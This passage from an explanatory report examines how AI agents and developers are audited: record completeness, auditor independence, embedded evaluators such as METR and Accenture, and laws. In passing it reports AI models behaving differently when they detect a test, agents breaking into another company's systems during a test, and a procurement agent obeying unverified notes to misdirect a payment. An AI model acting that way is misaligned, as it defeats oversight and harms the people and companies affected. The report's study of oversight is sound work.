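Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a case from Certisyn, the verification company that graded its own systems. Certisyn kept hashes of the content at 3,413 public web addresses to detect changes. It had to exclude 82 because its software might not have read the whole page. For 74, the content was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the software would read. The other eight were compressed files the software had cut off at the same limit. The hash of a truncated page is a correct hash of the part the software read, so signatures, witnesses and attestation would confirm it.

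The procurement agent's software could have a similar limit. If it read only the first 500 entries of the supplier register, an intact log might show that the software found no account for the supplier, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the register had none.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every record that an audit opinion depends on to declare its scope in three fields:

- whether the observation finished
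- which population it came from
- what it left out, and why

A record that does not declare its population and exclusions can support conclusions only about the part observed. This declaration is separate from the evidence grade, because an observation can be attested even if it is incomplete, and a complete one can still be altered. Whoever makes the record also makes the declaration, so it could be wrong, but an auditor can test it by recomputing the exclusions from the stated population.

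Missing events are harder to detect than truncated ones. An inclusion proof shows that a payment is in the log, but it can't reveal a payment that was never logged. Nian and colleagues note that an auditor often can't tell whether a step, such as a request for human approval, didn't happen or wasn't recorded. They suggest that software may have to mark the start and end of each phase of a run. For payments, the auditor can also compare the log with the company's bank statement.

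### Standards for agent records

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published documents on remote attestation (RFC 9334) and on services that issue receipts for signed statements (RFC 9943). Work on records specific to agents is at an earlier stage. *Agent Accountability Conformance* (Mih, 2026) proposes rules for checking records from several parties against each other. It is an individual draft that expires in February 2027, not an IETF standard. Its four record types come from another draft and are shown here with examples from the procurement case.

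| Record | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What a person asked for or approved | The instruction to pay invoices that are due |
| Action | What the agent did | The payment to 2086 |
| Delegation | Who passed the task to whom | The chain from the company to the agent |
| Authorisation transition | How permissions changed over time | An increase in the agent's payment limit |

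Under Mih's proposal, a manifest lists the records a case requires and specifies how to combine their results. If a required record is missing, the case can't pass. This addresses the problem of incomplete logs only for records that someone thought to require.

Two programs that check the same records must also reach the same result, so neither may use a language model's judgment during the check. Mih reports that two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of shared test cases, partly because of an unstated assumption. The proposed tests include faulty records that a program must reject, since a program that accepted everything could otherwise pass.

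These rules cover only what a program can work out from the records. If someone has defined the comparison in advance, the program can confirm that the account paid differs from the one the register returned. Whether the agent did what the company intended is a question of meaning, and Mih requires people to turn any such question into an explicit rule before it can affect the result.

Even a complete and genuine log doesn't show why the agent chose 2086. Nian and colleagues note that a trace shows what happened at each step but not what the step relied on. The log would contain both the note and the memory, so the auditor would still need the deletion tests described earlier. With a genuine log, though, the auditor could be confident of running those tests on the context the agent really had.

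## Who appoints, pays and admits the auditor

An auditor can rerun the payment to 2086 only if the company provides the log and access to the agent. The company usually also chooses the auditor, pays the fee and influences what the auditor publishes. Each of these powers can change the opinion that outsiders read, even if every auditor is honest.

Letting the vendor choose which audit report to publish makes a clean report weaker evidence, even if every auditor is honest. In an earlier example, an outside auditor gave a clean report to 98% of sound agents and 20% of faulty ones, and a clean report lowered a customer's estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.2%. Suppose the vendor can go to three such auditors in turn and publish only the first clean report. If their results are independent, a faulty agent now gets a clean report 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and a sound one almost always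 does. The published report then lowers the customer's estimate only from 10% to 5.1%.

A paid auditor has a reason to want next year's contract. Limits on access determine which faults the auditor can find. A company that controls publication can release favorable reports and withhold unfavorable ones, so it doesn't need to influence the auditor.

The term "third-party audit" covers different arrangements for appointing, paying and admitting the auditor. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. Their third-party category includes both public inspectors and private firms that the audited company pays. They therefore describe each system by details such as who selects the auditor, what access and legal protection the auditor has, and who must disclose the results.

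### Andersen and the rating agencies

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

Andersen's other clients then left, which shows that a ruined reputation can punish an auditor. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, doubts that this threat still deters auditors. Governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Lenders and shareholders bear much of the cost of a bad audit.

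The credit-rating agencies had a different problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate each package. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, Scholl writes, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but one that refused to give the top rating lost business immediately, while the penalties for careless ratings came years later.

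A ban on consulting would have removed Andersen's conflict of interest, but it wouldn't have stopped banks from shopping for ratings. People also remember both cases because they ended in disaster. They show how an auditor's incentives can corrupt an opinion, but not how often this happens or how much a reform would help.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) measured both in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat already required certain industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator.

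Over two years, the researchers and the regulator ran an experiment with 473 plants. They chose about half at random to move to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. Random assignment: the plant no longer chose its auditor.
2. Central payment: the auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, whatever the audit found.
3. Back-checks: a separate technical team measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
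4. Pay for accuracy: in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The researchers also took their own measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the true share was 59%. At least 52 of every 59 violating plants, or 88%, must therefore have received a false pass. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit. Although the auditors were outside firms, they were about as uninformative as the self-audit in the earlier example, which passed 90% of faulty agents.

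Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so incentives explain it better than competence does. The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, cut their emissions.

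The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received all of them together. A reformer who adopts only central payment, for example, can't count on the same results.

### How far the result applies to AI

The incentive problem carries over most directly to AI evaluators, who report the same pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

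Back-checks can also be used in audits of AI agents, at least for decisions with a checkable answer. A second team could take a random 20% of the payments an auditor had examined and check each account against a tamper-evident record of the supplier register from the day of the payment.

Other conditions in Gujarat were more favourable than those in AI. Particulate matter has a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement, whereas people disagree about what would make an AI developer's safety practices adequate. The regulator could also order plants to take part and punish them afterwards. An AI system may behave differently if it detects a test, much as a plant manager can reduce emissions on the day of an inspection. In WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators describe this behaviour in AI models as a growing problem.

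Random assignment also needs a large supply of auditors. Only a few developers make the most advanced models, and few outside organisations can assess them. If three are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, choosing randomly between the other two adds little. But many companies use agents for tasks such as paying invoices, and far more accountants and security firms could learn to audit those agents. The Gujarat design may therefore suit companies like the one in the invented case better than it suits the leading AI laboratories.

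### Audit-washing

A company can also commission an audit for the appearance of scrutiny. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes audit-washing as false assurance from an inadequate audit, which lets a company take credit for compliance it hasn't achieved.

One of its examples is the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission requires from some companies after a settlement. These measure a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against its services. Some of those rulings suggested that Google had broken wiretapping laws.

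Even a critical report can have little effect. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report called the company's approach too reactive and piecemeal, and some of its decisions serious setbacks for civil rights. The company promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all of them, and it had no obligation to adopt any. The auditors were evidently independent enough to criticise their client, but the audit had no agreed standard and no set consequence for a bad result.

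Companies can also exaggerate what a sound method has shown. Raji and colleagues report that Clearview AI cited a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union to claim that it was 100% accurate across all demographic groups. The claim did not cover whether Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces lawfully, which was the subject of several lawsuits.

Some of these problems come from ambiguous labels. Raji and colleagues cite Facebook's human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar as a third-party audit, because a non-profit carried it out. The German Marshall Fund cites what appears to be the same assessment as a self-audit. To judge how much to trust it, a reader needs to know who commissioned it, what the non-profit was allowed to see and who approved the text.

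### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models.

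According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, the negotiations were difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, fearing leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible and is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
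|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. METR's six evaluators have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions within narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

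Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it will generally try to share details when the need is serious enough. Withholding the architecture could make gradient-based attribution difficult without Anthropic's help, but it wouldn't prevent deletion tests.

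Clubic also reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. A month before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. The terms give METR more freedom to publish than Gyges might have expected, but they don't resolve the objection about authority.

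On 5 November, METR published an analysis of the pace of work at Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, so it is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome results.

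Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions and that he agreed with many of them. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check. He thought revealing what was driving the increase would have harmed the company commercially and helped competitors go faster too. That may well be right, but readers still have to trust METR on points they could have checked in an unredacted report.

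### Accenture, METR and the open letter

Anthropic was already doing business with the company that became its first embedded evaluator. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. In mid-October, Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were still at an early stage and gave them more limited access than METR had.

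Nine months before that announcement, Anthropic (2025) had said that the two companies were forming a joint business group and about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies adopt the product it is now evaluating, and a damaging report could hurt its own sales. An investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by WFAE, found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not mention this potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

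On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists its minimum conditions. An evaluator should not:

- belong to a leading AI company or be under its governance
- have other significant commercial business with such a company
- accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings

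Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The letter does not rule out direct payment. Anthropic says it will pay Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

Accenture is a very large firm, so it is less likely than a small non-profit to depend on one client's evaluation fees. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* also quotes Anthropic as saying that the agreement is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. But an evaluator with several clients can have the same conflict with each of them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

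METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That policy covers its investigation of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined OpenAI's internal records of the incident.

Refusing payment removes one incentive but leaves others. WFAE reports that METR has disclosed that early access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR also disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies. In an accounting audit, some of these relationships would count as familiarity threats.

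Even unpaid evaluators may have to share control of how their findings are worded. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final version.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of principal independence, which grades the auditor's freedom from the auditee's control, doesn't fit METR well. Accenture would probably get a 2 out of 3, because it is a separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays. METR would also get a 2, even though it takes no fee, because a 3 requires appointment by a third party and enforceable access, and METR has neither.

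Evaluators also lack time. SecureBio agreed to assess OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days and, according to WFAE, received four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall, which helps readers interpret the result.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

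Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think.

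Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing. Wang warned that remaining employees would learn to fear raising concerns or working with outsiders. In a joint letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and others.

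OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, as well as a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It agreed with the letter that models need to be monitored and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

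Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI has said that the misconduct went further, but has not given details. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons to keep the details of an employment case private.

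The dispute matters for auditing whichever account is true. If employees can't tell which conversations with an auditor are allowed, cautious ones will say less, and the auditor won't know what is missing. A written rule could reduce this risk by specifying what staff may tell a named auditor. It could also require a company that dismisses someone who has spoken to an auditor to give its reasons to someone outside management. In a related proposal in October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

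### What laws and the accord require

The next table compares five arrangements. The company in question is the AI developer, except in New York City, where it is the employer or the vendor of a hiring tool.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The company | The company | Data on the tool's selections | A summary of the results |
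| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | Nobody: the company assesses itself | The company | Its own | A declaration and an entry in an EU database |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | The company, from bodies that governments have approved | The company | Documents and data; the model itself if necessary | An entry in an EU database |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, by contract | The company | Depends on the contract | A registry of evaluators |
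| White House accord | The company | The company or the evaluator's funders | The company decides | Depends on the agreement |

In every row, the company chooses the auditor or audits itself. None of the arrangements has the random assignment or central payment that auditors had in Gujarat.

Local Law 144 has been in force the longest. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to commission a yearly bias audit before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. The auditor compares selection rates between groups by calculating an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The employer has to publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

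In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from only 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

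Enforcement was weak too. In a 2025 audit, New York's state comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the responsible city department had already reviewed. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 cases of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. This was similar to a back-check in Gujarat, except that it tested the regulator instead of the auditors.

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on self-assessment. The developer of a high-risk system checks its own compliance before selling the system, a procedure called conformity assessment. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and it can ask for access to the trained model if documents and tests are not enough. WFAE notes that the Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers of general-purpose models but does not require them.

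California's two laws regulate the evaluators. SB 813, by the state senator Jerry McNerney, establishes standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates the registry. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. A buyer can use a registry to identify an auditor, but will still need such standards to judge the auditor's work.

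In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI promised to monitor their systems and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate, what they see and what reaches the public.

None of these arrangements appears to require attribution for individual decisions or a test of calibration. New York's impact ratios describe a group of applicants, so they can't show why a tool rejected one of them. The EU Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state their systems' accuracy, which the developer of a badly calibrated system could do truthfully. Its right to an explanation concerns individual decisions, but it requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the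 role the system played, not a tested attribution. METR's approach to incidents comes closer to attribution. According to Tom's Guide, it involves reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. An auditor could add deletion tests to such a review, but no law obliges a company to allow them.

### Pooled fees, assignment and protected access

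Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would select and pay the assessors. AI companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each based on 2025 figures. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor and rotate assessors between companies. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

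Who selects the assessors matters as much as pooling the money. If companies paid into a fund but could still pick their own assessors, the assessors would have the same reason to please them as before. The largest contributors could also influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, should provide the first money, so the fund's independence would depend heavily on who sits on the non-profit's board and whether contributors could withdraw after a bad report.

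Assessors can also hope for a job at the company they are assessing, or still hold shares in it from when they worked there. Cooling-off periods address this by requiring a gap between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. Since the Enron scandal, US law has barred a firm from auditing a company for a year if certain of the company's senior executives came from the firm's audit team. In AI, long gaps would exclude many qualified people, because much of the expertise is inside a few laboratories. A ban on holding shares in the audited company would remove a direct financial interest and exclude fewer people.

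Some of the most important findings have come from outsiders whom no company appointed. Raji and colleagues describe how the US standards institute tested facial recognition for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after an outside project, Gender Shades, had exposed the problem. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, want companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Such researchers don't depend on a client, but they usually can't see an agent's logs. They could show, for instance, that a procurement agent tends to obey unverified notes, but not that a note caused the payment to 2086.

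### Whether verification bodies should compete

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, defends a market of licensed auditors. As Scholl describes the proposal, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license independent verification organisations to check them. Developers could volunteer for certification in return for partial protection from liability. A verification organisation that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence.

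Scholl objects that these bodies would compete on speed and cost. Developers want fast, cheap certification, so a body that did more than the minimum would lose clients. Customers won't necessarily correct this, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI system could fall on other people. The rating agencies were also certified by the government, and that didn't stop them from competing for clients in this way.

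Defenders reply that licensed experts could keep the technical facts separate from political decisions about what to enforce, and that competition would reward verification bodies that find better ways to measure safety. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to stop these bodies from competing by lowering their standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who developed a similar idea in 2023, would also let verification bodies impose penalties on developers, a power that Scholl says is missing from Fathom's version.

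The reply depends on whether the government can tell good verification from bad before a disaster. The rating agencies' mistakes took years to become visible, and the threat of losing a licence is weak if the evidence for withdrawing it arrives that late. A regulator could get that evidence sooner through back-checks, by repeating a random share of each body's tests or by planting known faults in agents and counting how many each body finds.

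Scholl also considers random assignment, but argues that it would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. It would end competition for clients, but auditors could still compete on accuracy, as they did in the second year in Gujarat, when their pay depended partly on how well their readings matched the back-checks. A regulator could assign licensed bodies at random and give more work to those that found the most planted faults with the fewest false alarms. Nobody has tried this with AI, and a body might learn to find planted faults without getting better at finding real ones.

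In the Jefferson Public Radio report, Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent audits done only for show. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in the same report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only to satisfy a law, and that this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. For a company with a procurement agent, the minimum might be a single annual accuracy figure for all its payments, with no separate figure for payments to suppliers that had changed their accounts.
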